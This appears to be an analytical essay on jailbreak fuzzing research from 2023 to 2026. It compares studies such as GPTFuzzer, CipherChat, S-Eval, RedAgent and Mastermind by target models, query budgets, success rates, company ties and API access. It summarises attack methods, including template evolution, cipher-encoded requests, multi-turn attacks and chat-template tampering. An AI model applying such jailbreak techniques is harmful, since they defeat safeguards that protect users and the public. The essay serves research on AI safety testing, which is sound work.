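The team tested this design by replacing or removing parts of it. When the fuzzer picked templates at random, its best template had a 34% success rate on Llama-2-7B. The rate rose to 54% with the standard scoring rule and 58% with the team's own method. That last four-point gain is not much larger than the three-point standard deviation between runs, so most of the improvement came from using past success to choose templates, not from the team's particular method. Removing any one of the five ways of rewriting a template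 lowered the success rate by two to six points.

### What a query budget bought

General templates are expensive to find because every candidate has to face every question on every model:

templates tried = query budget ÷ (questions × models)

The different versions of the study used different budgets, but they usually allowed for the same number of templates.

| Search for general templates | Questions × models | Budget | Templates tried |
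|---|---|---|---|
| Early preprint, one model | 20 × 1 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Early preprint, three models | 20 × 3 | 30,000 | 500 |
| Later preprint, three models | 100 × 3 | 80,000 | about 266 |
| Conference paper, one model | 100 × 1 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Conference paper, three models | 100 × 3 | 150,000 | 500 |

The conference paper's mention of 50,000 mutations must therefore refer to queries.

The three-model search ran on GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and a template earned a reward only if it worked on all three. Each new template required 300 queries, and each model received 50,000 queries in a run. The team could run two of the models itself, so only a third of the queries went to a paid service.

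All the other models appeared only in the transfer test, which sent each one at most 500 queries, or 1% of the number sent to each search model. Repeating the test with the templates from all five runs would raise the maximum to 2,500 per model.

The small number of prompts made it practical for Yu and colleagues to test Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Bard through web pages. At one prompt a minute, 500 prompts take a little over eight hours. A search with 50,000 would take almost five weeks without a break.

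The team could reach GPT-4 through an API, but most likely left it out of the search because five runs would have been slow and expensive. When the team compared possible judges, GPT-4 took 87 minutes to classify 1,540 replies, and GPT-3.5 took just over nine. At those speeds, 50,000 queries would take about two days on GPT-4 and five hours on GPT-3.5, and full answers would take longer than the one-word verdicts in that test. Yu and colleagues also complain about GPT-4's rate limits and give its price as a reason not to use it as the judge.

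The team queried Llama-2-7B, which it could use without a fee, more than any other model. All the tests of alternative selection rules and rewriting methods used it. These tests covered nine variants with a budget of 50,000 queries each, for a total of at least 450,000. The team developed and checked its method on this open-weight model, and tried only the finished templates on the most advanced commercial models.

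The transfer results therefore show how well templates made for one set of models work on another. They probably understate what a direct search would achieve, as Yu and colleagues suggest in the preprint.

In the conference paper, the five best templates got seven models to answer more than 80% of 100 new questions: Vicuna-13B, Baichuan-13B, ChatGLM2-6B, two larger versions of Llama-2, Claude 1.2 and PaLM 2. Vicuna-13B and the two Llama-2 models are larger versions of models used in the search, so their high rates are less surprising. The results on Baichuan, ChatGLM, Claude and PaLM are better evidence that the templates work across different models.

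Gemini 1.0 was the most resistant. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had red-teamed it extensively, but they offer no direct evidence. Filters outside the model could also explain the result, especially if the team used the public chatbot. The conference paper does not explain how the team accessed Gemini, and it cites the website of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, as its reference for the model. With at most 500 prompts per run and no search on Gemini itself, the test cannot show whether Gemini was safer or just differed more from the three models used in the search.

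### Why these models

The two versions of the study have very similar target lists.

| Role and access | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Search, open-weight | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B |
| Search, paid API | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 (newer version) |
| Transfer only, Chinese open-weight | Baichuan-13B, ChatGLM2-6B | Baichuan-13B, ChatGLM2-6B |
| Transfer only, other open-weight | Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B | Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B |
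| Transfer only, closed | GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Bard | GPT-4, Claude 1.2, Claude 2.0, PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 |

Every model that the team added for the conference came from Google or Anthropic. The Chinese models stayed the same, so their share fell from two of 12 to two of 15. Neither list includes an Ant model or any closed Chinese chatbot. Yu and colleagues' conference slides include Alibaba's Qwen among the models that show why automated testing is necessary, but the paper does not test it.

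Ant clearly helped bring about the project and probably influenced its method, since it hosted the internship on this exact subject and its own fuzzing specialist supervised the work. There is much less evidence that it influenced the choice of questions or target models. The questions cover crime, discrimination and toxic content in general rather than risks specific to a financial company, and almost any university group might have chosen the same models. It is unclear why no Ant model was included. Ant may have had no interest in testing its own models this way, or it may have tested them privately and not published the results.

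Convenience explains the roles of the models much better. The team searched for jailbreak templates on models it could query cheaply and often, and used the transfer test on the others. Convenience also explains the choice of the two Chinese models, which were free to download and, at 13 billion and six billion parameters, small enough to run on the team's server. Unlike Ernie in the MasterKey study, they were given the same test as the American models. But the templates and questions shown in the papers are in English, so the results are limited evidence of how these models respond to Chinese users.

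Yu and colleagues made some choices for comparability rather than convenience. In the preprint, they write that they attacked first one model and then several, following the experimental setting of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others. They ran Zou's method, which needs a model's weights, on Vicuna to obtain attacks to compare with their own. Using Vicuna in their own search made that comparison more natural. The conference paper repeats most of the target list, so readers can view the two versions side by side, but the success rates are not directly comparable because of the newer questions and model versions.

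These explanations can all be true. Ant's influence is visible in the subject and the people, while access and earlier research are enough to explain the choice of models.

Access also affected the rival methods, as the comparison with MasterKey shows. In the conference paper's charts, a method labelled "Masterkey" performs far worse than LLM-Fuzzer. In the preprint, the team produced this baseline by giving MasterKey's rewriting instruction to ChatGPT rather than to the Nanyang-led team's specially trained version of Vicuna. The conference paper describes the baseline less precisely, as following the original procedure to rewrite the five human-written templates with the most votes.

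In the MasterKey team's own tests, the trained model's prompts succeeded about two and a half times as often as those rewritten by GPT-3.5. LLM-Fuzzer therefore beat a "Masterkey" that was close to the weaker of these two. It might well have beaten the trained model too, since it had many more attempts to improve each template, but the experiment did not test this. Unlike the Nanyang group's templates, its trained model had not passed easily from one project to another.

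### After the internship

Yu kept working on both fuzzing and language models. In 2024 he co-wrote BandFuzz, which coordinates several fuzzers for ordinary software. He also lists PromptFuzz from that year, which applies fuzzing to prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a model's original instructions by inserting new ones into the text it reads. In their slides for the 2024 conference, the LLM-Fuzzer team proposed two further ideas from software testing: measuring how much of the target each test exercises, and tracing how an input spreads through the system. Both would probably require access to the model's internals, which would lead future fuzzers to target open-weight models even more often.

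Yu, a doctoral student at Northwestern, also interned at a second Chinese company. From September to December 2024 he worked at ByteDance in San Francisco on benchmarks for red-teaming language models. As at Ant, his project was in his own field, but this internship was in the United States.

Jiahao Yu's co-author Zheng Yu later led PatchAgent, a program that repairs software flaws. Jiahao Yu's website reports that it has fixed more than ten real-world bugs. Within a few years, Jiahao Yu, the former Ant intern, had worked for two Chinese companies and joined a team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He had also started his own group at NYU Abu Dhabi, whose website describes him as an assistant professor of computer engineering and head of the Secure Reasoning Lab.

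## 2023 to 2025: Tencent, Alibaba and other companies in university teams

Like staff at Ant Group, employees of Tencent, Alibaba and the American security company Palo Alto Networks wrote papers on jailbreaks with Chinese universities between 2023 and 2025. If companies steered this research, their joint papers should differ from university papers in the models they test or in their aims, but only Alibaba's clearly does. It presents a safety test for a wide range of models, several of them Chinese, whereas the Tencent and Palo Alto Networks papers present attacks and test no Chinese model in their main experiments.

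### CipherChat and Tencent's language researchers

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, August 2023) introduced CipherChat. It puts a forbidden request into a cipher or another unusual form of writing, on the theory that a model's safety training mostly covers ordinary language.

Six of the seven authors list Tencent AI Lab as an affiliation. Three worked only there, and a footnote identifies the other three as interns, who also list the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) or its sister university in Shenzhen. The seventh, corresponding author Pinjia He, is at the Shenzhen university. The only funder named is the National Natural Science Foundation of China. By contrast, GPTFuzzer has one Ant author on the conference paper, and Ant is its only named funder. Neither the author list nor the acknowledgements alone would be enough to measure a company's part in both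 projects.

The Tencent researchers also came from a different field than Ant's Xingwei Lin, a fuzzing specialist. Four of CipherChat's authors had already studied how well ChatGPT translates, and five worked on a study of model safety in different languages. Tencent has a security group, Zhuque Lab, which makes a testing tool, but no CipherChat author lists it as an affiliation. The paper's main question, whether safety training carries over from one form of language to another, is a natural one for language researchers.

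Yuan and colleagues took 199 questions from each of 11 categories in a Chinese safety benchmark and translated them into English. They tested eight models, all developed outside China. The main tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and smaller ones used an older OpenAI model, Claude 2, Falcon and three sizes of Llama 2.

With the most effective English encoding, 72.1% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe, compared with 23.7% of GPT-3.5's. In Chinese, the figures were 45.2% and 17.4%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that more powerful models are less safe when people write to them in cipher.

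Much of that gap comes from GPT-3.5 often failing to reply sensibly. In a sample of 50 encoded English questions about crime, GPT-3.5 replied sensibly to 48% and GPT-4 to all of them. On the full set of crime questions, 37.2% of GPT-3.5's replies and 68.3% of GPT-4's were unsafe. If the sample is typical, about 78% of GPT-3.5's sensible replies were unsafe, a higher share than GPT-4's. Claude 2 is a counterexample to the claim in the paper's title, because it replied sensibly to 96% of questions in the same encoding and none of its replies was unsafe.

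Yuan and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that publishing such weaknesses in full helps make future systems more robust. They do not mention contacting OpenAI before publishing. The paper does not cover any Tencent product, so the company's influence shows in who did the work and perhaps in their research question, but not in the choice of models.

### FuzzLLM, a comparison without a large company

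FuzzLLM appeared in September 2023, the same month as GPTFuzzer. An online index lists Yao, Zhang and Harris under Wuhan University and the University of California, Irvine, but gives no employer for the fourth author, Marcel Carlsson. It is therefore probable, but not certain, that no large company was involved in the paper.

*FuzzLLM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program meant to help model owners find weaknesses before release. It combines outlines of common jailbreak types with forbidden questions to produce thousands of prompts. Unlike GPTFuzzer, it does not use a model's replies to decide what to try next. The team proposed using the unsafe replies it uncovered for safety training.

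The team tested six open-weight models, including the Chinese model ChatGLM2-6B, and two commercial ones, using samples of 2,100 prompts for each model. The prompts succeeded in 61.7% of attempts on ChatGLM2, 75.3% on Vicuna, 23.6% on GPT-3.5 and 13.5% on GPT-4.

ChatGLM2 came fourth among the six open-weight models, but a lower attack success rate does not always mean better safeguards. The rate for Meta's original LLaMA was 51.7%, although the Nanyang-led ChatGPT study had found that LLaMA had no mechanism for refusing. Many of its apparently safe replies probably just failed to answer the question.

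*FuzzLLM* also drew on the Nanyang group's work. Its questions follow the eight forbidden topics in the ChatGPT study, and its team rebuilt MasterKey's rewriting step for comparison because the group had not released its test data. The two approaches performed similarly. FuzzLLM's prompts succeeded 13.5% of the time on GPT-4 and 75.3% on Vicuna, compared with 11.9% and 80.3% for the rewritten prompts.

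FuzzLLM shows that a team did not need a large company to test a Chinese model or to write for developers.

### S-Eval, a safety test for many models

*S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the strongest company involvement of these projects. Seven researchers from Zhejiang University and five from Alibaba, all based in Hangzhou, wrote the paper. The first author, Xiaohan Yuan, is not the Yuan who worked on CipherChat. The paper has no internship footnote and lists no funder. ISSTA (2025), a software-testing conference, scheduled the talk for 27 June 2025 in a session on AI testing.

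The team set out to build a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. It covers 102 risks, from drug crimes to bad medical advice, with 10,000 questions each in Chinese and English. The team then combined every question with ten kinds of jailbreak:

20,000 questions + (20,000 questions × 10 jailbreaks) = 220,000 prompts

Researchers can show that a new attack matters by trying it on one or two famous chatbots, which readers already assume to be well defended. A benchmark has to be tested on many models of different strengths, because it is useful only if it separates better models from worse ones. The S-Eval team criticises an older benchmark, AdvBench, because most models scored 95% or more on it. On S-Eval's plain questions, without jailbreaks, scores ranged from 46.7% to 79.7% in Chinese and from 34.2% to 87.6% in English.

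Testing many models is also easier with a benchmark than with a fuzzer's search, because every model gets the same finished questions. The team still cited limited computing resources and tested a sample of 22,000 prompts, half in each language. IS2Lab's *S-Eval Leaderboard* now offers the benchmark in four sizes, and the smallest matches that sample.

The main results cover 17 models, seven of them Chinese: three versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie, Baichuan2, ChatGLM3 and Yi. Eleven of the 17 were tested in Chinese. If Ernie was tested on the full sample, it received 22,000 prompts, compared with the 400 pairs of prompts and questions in the MasterKey study.

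The team also used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-14B-Chat to build both the program that writes the test prompts and the judge that marks the replies. They chose it for its ability in Chinese and English, and retrained one copy to stop it refusing to write harmful questions. GPT-4 refused 80% of the team's requests for questions about crime, and only 12.3% of the requests produced a usable question. The retrained Qwen produced one 82.8% of the time.

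Any university could have downloaded the same Qwen model, but skilled labour was harder to find. Experts with years of experience reviewing online content wrote or collected the first test questions, and specialists corrected GPT-4's labels on the 100,000 question-and-answer pairs used to train the judge. Alibaba may well have supplied some of these people, though the paper does not name their employers.

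### How Alibaba's own models scored

The S-Eval team tested Qwen alongside its competitors and published the scores. The table shows the percentage of plain harmful questions each model handled safely (higher is better) and the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded (lower is better).

| Model | Safe replies, Chinese | Safe replies, English | Jailbreak success, Chinese | Jailbreak success, English |
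|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 60.5 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.5 | 73.5 | 51.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 73.1 | 71.5 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Ernie 4.0 | 79.7 | 87.6 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 66.6 | 77.4 | 61.9 | 52.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 59.7 | 57.7 | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Yi-34B | 46.7 | 39.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.7 | 60.0 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 52.0 | 40.2 | 33.2 |
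| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 53.9 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 58.8 |

On plain questions, Qwen-72B ranked second of 11 models in Chinese and sixth of 17 in English. It handled more of these questions safely than GPT-4-Turbo did, but jailbreaks worked on it much more often than on GPT-4-Turbo. The paper reports the jailbreak result even though it would not help advertise Qwen, and it ranks Baidu's Ernie above every version of Qwen on plain questions.

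One of the ten jailbreak types uses templates for which the team cites Yu and colleagues, who developed GPTFuzzer. This brought work from an Ant internship into a test that Alibaba researchers helped to build. It is unclear whether people wrote these templates or the fuzzer produced them. In English, the templates succeeded in 88.0% of attempts on Qwen-72B and 20.6% on GPT-4-Turbo. OpenAI's longer experience with public ChatGPT jailbreaks is a likely reason for the difference.

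Testing in two languages also showed that another jailbreak type worked on Ernie in 2.0% of attempts in Chinese but 97.2% in English. The S-Eval team concludes that Ernie's outer filter fails to recognise this attack in English. Ernie handled plain English questions more safely than Chinese ones, so its English defences were not weak in general.

The Qwen-based judge is the main reason for caution about these scores. To check it, people labelled 2,000 replies, all from Qwen-7B-Chat. The judge's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, was 92.2% in Chinese and 88.2% in English, compared with 78.0% and 72.4% for GPT-4-Turbo. This does not show how accurately it marks replies from Ernie, Llama or GPT-4, whose style may differ from Qwen's.

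Across the English replies of 12 models, scores from Alibaba's judge had a correlation of 0.92 with those from LLaMA-Guard-2, a safety classifier made by Meta. The ranking therefore does not seem to depend heavily on the use of Alibaba's judge. The exact percentages are less certain, because LLaMA-Guard-2 caught only 41% of unsafe English replies in the team's accuracy test.

The team also measured the share of questions on which at least one of the ten jailbreaks worked. In Chinese, it was above 95% for every model and 99.8% for Qwen-72B. These rates need even more careful reading because the judge's mistakes add up across jailbreaks. Its accuracy figures suggest that it wrongly flags about 4.5% of safe Chinese replies. Over ten independent attempts, such mistakes alone would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 37% of questions. Most of the failures are probably real, because several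 individual jailbreaks had high success rates, but small differences between models near 100% mean little.

The benchmark also had users outside the research team. In the 2024 paper, the S-Eval team reports that an unnamed "industrial partner" was using it to test models that served millions of people. In the abstract of a later journal version, Yuan, Li and Wang name the partner as Alibaba. The project log on IS2Lab's *S-Eval* page records a new round of model scores in October 2025 and the release of Octopus, a downloadable safety judge. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), of the Indian technology company Infosys, list S-Eval among the benchmarks that researchers use to look for weaknesses in AI systems.

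### RedAgent and an American security company

*RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2024) has six authors at Zhejiang University, one at Palo Alto Networks and one at the University of North Texas, but none at a Chinese company. The paper has no internship footnote or acknowledgements, so it does not show what Palo Alto Networks contributed beyond an author.

RedAgent uses several language models to plan jailbreaks, write them and judge the replies. It keeps a record of what worked and adapts its requests to the target's purpose. The team tested it with 50 forbidden requests on six general models, none of them Chinese, and compared it with four other methods, including GPTFuzzer. The following figures are the percentage of requests that each method got the models to fulfil within 40 queries per request.

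| Target | GPTFuzzer | RedAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 100 |
| Gemini Pro | 98 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 74 |

The limit probably put GPTFuzzer at a disadvantage. In its own conference tests, it could use up to 500 queries per question, although those questions were deliberately difficult. The RedAgent team also suggests that fuzzers built on well-known templates stop working once developers block those templates. GPTFuzzer's results of 98% on Gemini Pro and 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit that explanation but do not prove it.

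RedAgent's speed also varied by model. According to the paper's introduction, it succeeds within five queries in most cases. It averaged fewer than four queries on Vicuna, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but between 5.7 and 9.5 on the other three models.

The team then tested RedAgent on 60 popular custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people had adapted for purposes such as programming or video scripts and published in OpenAI's store. RedAgent jailbroke all 60, averaging 1.2 to 2.6 queries depending on the category. The team concludes that applications with added data or tools are more vulnerable than the underlying models.

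The comparison does not support that conclusion well, because RedAgent had to use a fixed list of requests for the general models but invented a harmful request to suit each custom GPT. The tailored requests might have been easier to fulfil, even if the custom GPTs were no weaker than GPT-4 itself.

The team says it told OpenAI and Meta about its findings, and it planned to withhold its code until the known threats had been dealt with. It does not mention telling Google or Anthropic, whose models it had also jailbroken. Its disclosure still went further than CipherChat's, although the CipherChat team had much closer ties to a company.

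### Papers with and without company authors

The table compares these four projects with MasterKey and GPTFuzzer. The S-Eval count includes only the 17 models in the main results, although the team tested 21. The other counts include models from smaller supporting tests.

| Project | Company listed by an author | Models tested | Chinese models | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasterKey | None | 5 | 1, in a small test | Attack |
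| CipherChat | Tencent | 8 | 0 | Attack |
| FuzzLLM | None known | 8 | 1 | Test generator |
| GPTFuzzer, conference version | Ant Group | 15 | 2 | Attack |
| S-Eval | Alibaba | 17 | 7 | Benchmark |
| RedAgent | Palo Alto Networks | 6, plus 60 custom GPTs | 0 | Attack |

The three papers with a Chinese company include a larger share of Chinese models than the other three, but only because of S-Eval. In the table, the company papers have nine Chinese models among 40 (23%), while the others have two among 19 (11%), leaving aside the custom GPTs. Without S-Eval, the remaining company papers, by Ant and Tencent, have two among 23 (9%), slightly less than the papers without a Chinese company.

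The type of product explains the choice of models better than the authors' employers do. RedAgent and S-Eval both appeared in 2024, and Kui Ren of Zhejiang University is an author of both. The main results of the S-Eval benchmark cover seven Chinese models, while RedAgent covers none. Chinese models were clearly available to researchers at Zhejiang by then, so RedAgent's team must have left them out for other reasons. The team's interest in OpenAI's store would explain part of its choice.

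A company can still influence research by deciding what to build. Alibaba has an obvious use for a test that compares Qwen with its rivals, and the benchmark might have covered fewer Chinese models without its five Alibaba authors. But one paper is not enough to tell whether the choice of models reflects Alibaba's influence or the needs of a benchmark. A university team could also have built a bilingual benchmark, and FuzzLLM had already included a Chinese model without an obvious commercial reason.

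University papers can also be narrow in what they test. *PAPILLON*, by researchers at Nanyang, Wuhan University and Zhejiang University, tested seven models using only English prompts and left other languages for future work.

The group is also too small and uneven to represent Chinese companies as a whole. It includes nothing from Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance or the security company 360, though their researchers may have published such work.

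Published papers also omit tests that companies keep private. Alibaba used S-Eval on models with millions of users, but the Qwen scores in the 2024 paper are for versions that anyone could download. Tencent could also have tested its models privately, so their absence from CipherChat is weak evidence that the company did not look for jailbreaks in them.

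## 2024 to 2026: which models were attacked, and who could reach them

Chinese open-weight models became standard targets for jailbreak fuzzers between 2024 and 2026, but researchers kept testing American models. Five fuzzing papers from those years have authors in mainland China or Singapore. All five include at least one OpenAI model, even though OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. The price of queries clearly limited how much the teams tested closed models, while regional bans had much less visible effect on which ones they chose.

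### Five fuzzers and their targets

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) presents JailFuzzer, a tool that searches for prompts that make image generators produce sexual or violent pictures. Four of the five authors work at Shandong University and the fifth at Netflix's Eyeline Studios. *PAPILLON* followed in September 2024 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

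The other three fuzzers date from 2026. Mastermind spreads a forbidden request over a whole conversation. Two of its developers are at Southeast University in Nanjing, one is at Nanyang, and two are at the research institute of OPPO, a Chinese phone maker. Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 models in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe TriageFuzz, which is designed to need few queries, in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*. All nine authors are at Shandong University, and three of them also worked on JailFuzzer.

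*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes from five researchers at Tianjin University and one at Monash University in Australia. It alters a model's chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. This template is part of the software around the model and is unrelated to the jailbreak templates that GPTFuzzer evolves.

| Fuzzer | Institutions | Company author | Open-weight targets | Closed models and commercial services |
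|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailFuzzer, August 2024 | Shandong (China), Netflix Eyeline Studios (US) | Netflix | Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL and 3 | DALL·E 3 |
| PAPILLON, September 2024 | Nanyang (Singapore), Wuhan and Zhejiang (China) | None | Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco, Baichuan2 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro |
| Mastermind, January 2026 | Southeast and OPPO (China), Nanyang (Singapore) | OPPO | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Qwen2.5 (three sizes), DeepSeek V3 and R1 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
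| TriageFuzz, March 2026 | Shandong (China) | None | Gemma 1 and 2, Llama 3 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 (two sizes) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| TemplateFuzz, April 2026 | Tianjin (China), Monash (Australia) | None | Llama 2 (three sizes), Llama 3, Gemma 3 (two sizes), Qwen2.5 (three sizes), Qwen3 (two sizes), DeepSeek-7B | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-Chat, DeepSeek-Reasoner |

Some open-weight models are too large to run on a team's own machines. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and R1 need far more memory than most university servers have, so Li and colleagues probably used a hosted version. For a supporting test on the largest Llama 3.3 model, the *PAPILLON* team links to a copy hosted by Nvidia.

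The three Stable Diffusion models that JailFuzzer attacked were downloaded and had no safeguards of their own, so Dong and colleagues paired them with external safety filters, some of which came from Stable Diffusion's own software. The results on those models therefore depend on which filters the team selected. Only the DALL·E 3 test measured the defences of a commercial product, and JailFuzzer got past its filters about 80% of the time.

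### Qwen and DeepSeek join the list

The change is large in a simple count of models. The next table compares the three fuzzers from 2026 with five earlier projects: MasterKey, CipherChat, FuzzLLM, the conference version of GPTFuzzer, and RedAgent. It omits S-Eval, which targeted an unusually high share of Chinese models because it was built as a benchmark. It also omits RedAgent's custom GPTs.

| Type of target | Five projects, 2023 to 2024 | Three fuzzers, 2026 |
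|---|---|---|
| Closed American models | 20 (48%) | 13 (32%) |
| Chinese models | 4 (10%) | 16 (39%) |
| Other open-weight models | 18 (43%) | 12 (29%) |
| Total | 42 | 41 |

PAPILLON falls between the two periods in time and looks more like the first, with one Chinese model among seven.

The share of closed American models fell mainly because projects tested more models overall. The earlier projects tested an average of four closed American models each, and the 2026 fuzzers averaged slightly more than four. Mastermind raised the 2026 average by testing eight, while TriageFuzz tested three and TemplateFuzz two. The average number of Chinese models per project rose from less than one to more than five.

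Counting models also exaggerates the change, because one family can appear in several sizes. Eleven of the 16 Chinese targets in 2026 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the other five are from DeepSeek. GPTFuzzer had already tested models from two Chinese developers, Baichuan and Zhipu, in 2023. TemplateFuzz tests nine Chinese models, but they also come from only two developers. All three 2026 papers test Qwen, two also test DeepSeek, and none tests Baichuan, ChatGLM or Ernie.

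How the teams use these models has changed more clearly. GPTFuzzer used its two Chinese models only for a transfer test. In 2026 the teams ran their full searches on Qwen. Shen and colleagues also searched directly on a small DeepSeek model.

Chinese models have also become research tools. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to plan Mastermind's conversations. Shen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Chat to write new pieces of chat template, work for which a team in Tianjin would most likely have paid OpenAI in 2023. They also used it instead of ChatGPT when they rebuilt GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM for comparison, citing cost, and say they checked the substitution by reproducing results from the original papers.

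The Mastermind study still used an American model, GPT-4o, to judge every target, including the Chinese ones. The three 2026 teams also still took their questions from English-language collections (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongReject). As in the MasterKey study, this leaves the specifically Chinese restrictions untested, so these papers reveal little about how Qwen models handle politically sensitive questions in Chinese.

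The Chinese models in the Mastermind study were not unusually weak on the shared English questions. The attack success rate on HarmBench averaged 92% for the five Chinese models and 83% for the eight closed American ones, but most of that gap comes from GPT-5 (60%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (67%). The other six American models averaged 89%.

### How old the targets were

OpenAI's models appear in all five papers, and the GPT versions range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Of the four papers on language models, three include Gemini and two include Claude.

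The following table gives the age of the newest target of each kind when the paper appeared, counted from the model's first public release.

| Fuzzer | Newest closed American target | Age in months | Newest open-weight target | Age in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailFuzzer | DALL·E 3 | 10 | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 |
| PAPILLON | GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | 8 | Baichuan2 | 12 |
| Mastermind | GPT-5 | 5 | DeepSeek R1 | 12 |
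| TriageFuzz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 | 18 |
| TemplateFuzz | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | Qwen3 | 12 |

Mastermind was the most up to date of the 2026 papers, but its only Claude model was 11 months old, and Anthropic had released several newer ones by then, including Claude Opus 4.5. TemplateFuzz used a GPT-4 model from 2023. DeepSeek-Chat, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Qwen-Plus are names for services whose underlying models change, so the name alone doesn't identify the version or its age.

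Part of the delay is the time between experiment and publication. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own API in October 2025, so Chen and colleagues probably ran that test at least four months before their paper appeared. This still leaves more than a year in which newer models were available.

The age of the targets matters because newer models were often harder to jailbreak. In the *PAPILLON* team's supporting tests, the fuzzer succeeded on every question against the largest Llama 2 model but on only 64% against Llama 3.3. Mastermind had its lowest success rate on GPT-5, its newest target. If Li and colleagues had stopped at GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, they would have reported a 93% success rate against OpenAI's best models, making OpenAI's defences look much weaker.

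Shen and colleagues used the smallest Llama 2 model, from 2023, to measure what each part of TemplateFuzz contributed. They chose it because earlier studies had used it and found it hard to jailbreak. This helps readers compare fuzzers, but the results are weak evidence of how safe products are in 2026.

### What the developers' rules allowed

OpenAI has never officially supported use of its API in mainland China or Hong Kong, but until mid-2024 developers there could often use it anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed them to say that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. This cut off the most direct way to use OpenAI's models, but Microsoft, which also sells them through its Azure cloud service, said at the time that its offering to customers in China had not changed.

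Anthropic also excludes China from its list of supported countries. On 5 September 2025 it barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported country, wherever that organisation operates. This excluded a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which would previously have qualified by its address. Google does not offer the Gemini API in mainland China either.

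None of these rules prevents a university researcher in Singapore, Australia or the United States from opening an account. Four of the five teams had a co-author in one of those countries, so each had at least one member who could have obtained access directly:

- JailFuzzer had the Netflix researcher in the United States.
- PAPILLON and Mastermind had authors at Nanyang.
- TemplateFuzz had one at Monash.

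TriageFuzz reports results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although everyone on the team works at Shandong University. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers join cross-border teams partly to reach American models.

How they reached those models is unclear. In describing their experiments, Chen and colleagues write only that they used commercial models through APIs, and Li and colleagues are equally brief. Neither description identifies an account holder, a cloud provider or the country from which the team sent its queries. Possible routes include a foreign account, a cloud service such as Azure and a company that resells access.

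Chen and colleagues, the Shandong team, cite Anthropic's rate limits in a footnote that links to a page hosted by Apifox, a Chinese service for API documentation, rather than to Anthropic's own website. This suggests that they relied on Chinese intermediaries for information about Claude, but it does not show that they queried Claude through one.

Shen and colleagues also mention Azure, but only as an example of a service where customers may be able to change part of a chat template. They do not say they used it to reach GPT-4.

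Mastermind's position under Anthropic's rules is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues could have tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before or after Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025. Their experiments ran until at least August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, one of the models they tested. The new rule would have made little difference to OPPO's staff in China, whom the older restriction on location already covered.

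### How much testing the teams could afford

A model on a target list may have been tested much less than the list suggests, as Ernie was in the MasterKey study. Later teams also tended to test closed models less. Each figure below is for one fuzzer on one model. The figures for PAPILLON and TriageFuzz are upper limits, because a search stops when it succeeds. They assume 50 and 200 questions respectively, as the reported percentages imply.

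| Fuzzer | Test on an open-weight model | Test on a closed model or commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| JailFuzzer | 200 prompts to disguise | 100 prompts to disguise |
| PAPILLON | 50 questions × 100 queries = 5,000 | 50 questions × 100 queries = 5,000 |
| Mastermind | 200 requests | 200 requests |
| TriageFuzz | 200 questions × 100 queries = 20,000 | 200 questions × 25 queries = 5,000 |
| TemplateFuzz | 520 questions × 100 rounds = 52,000 | 100 questions × 50 rounds = 5,000 |

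Dong and colleagues halved the DALL·E 3 test to reduce costs. The *PAPILLON* team kept the number of queries equal but limited the length of its prompts, partly because API providers charge by length.

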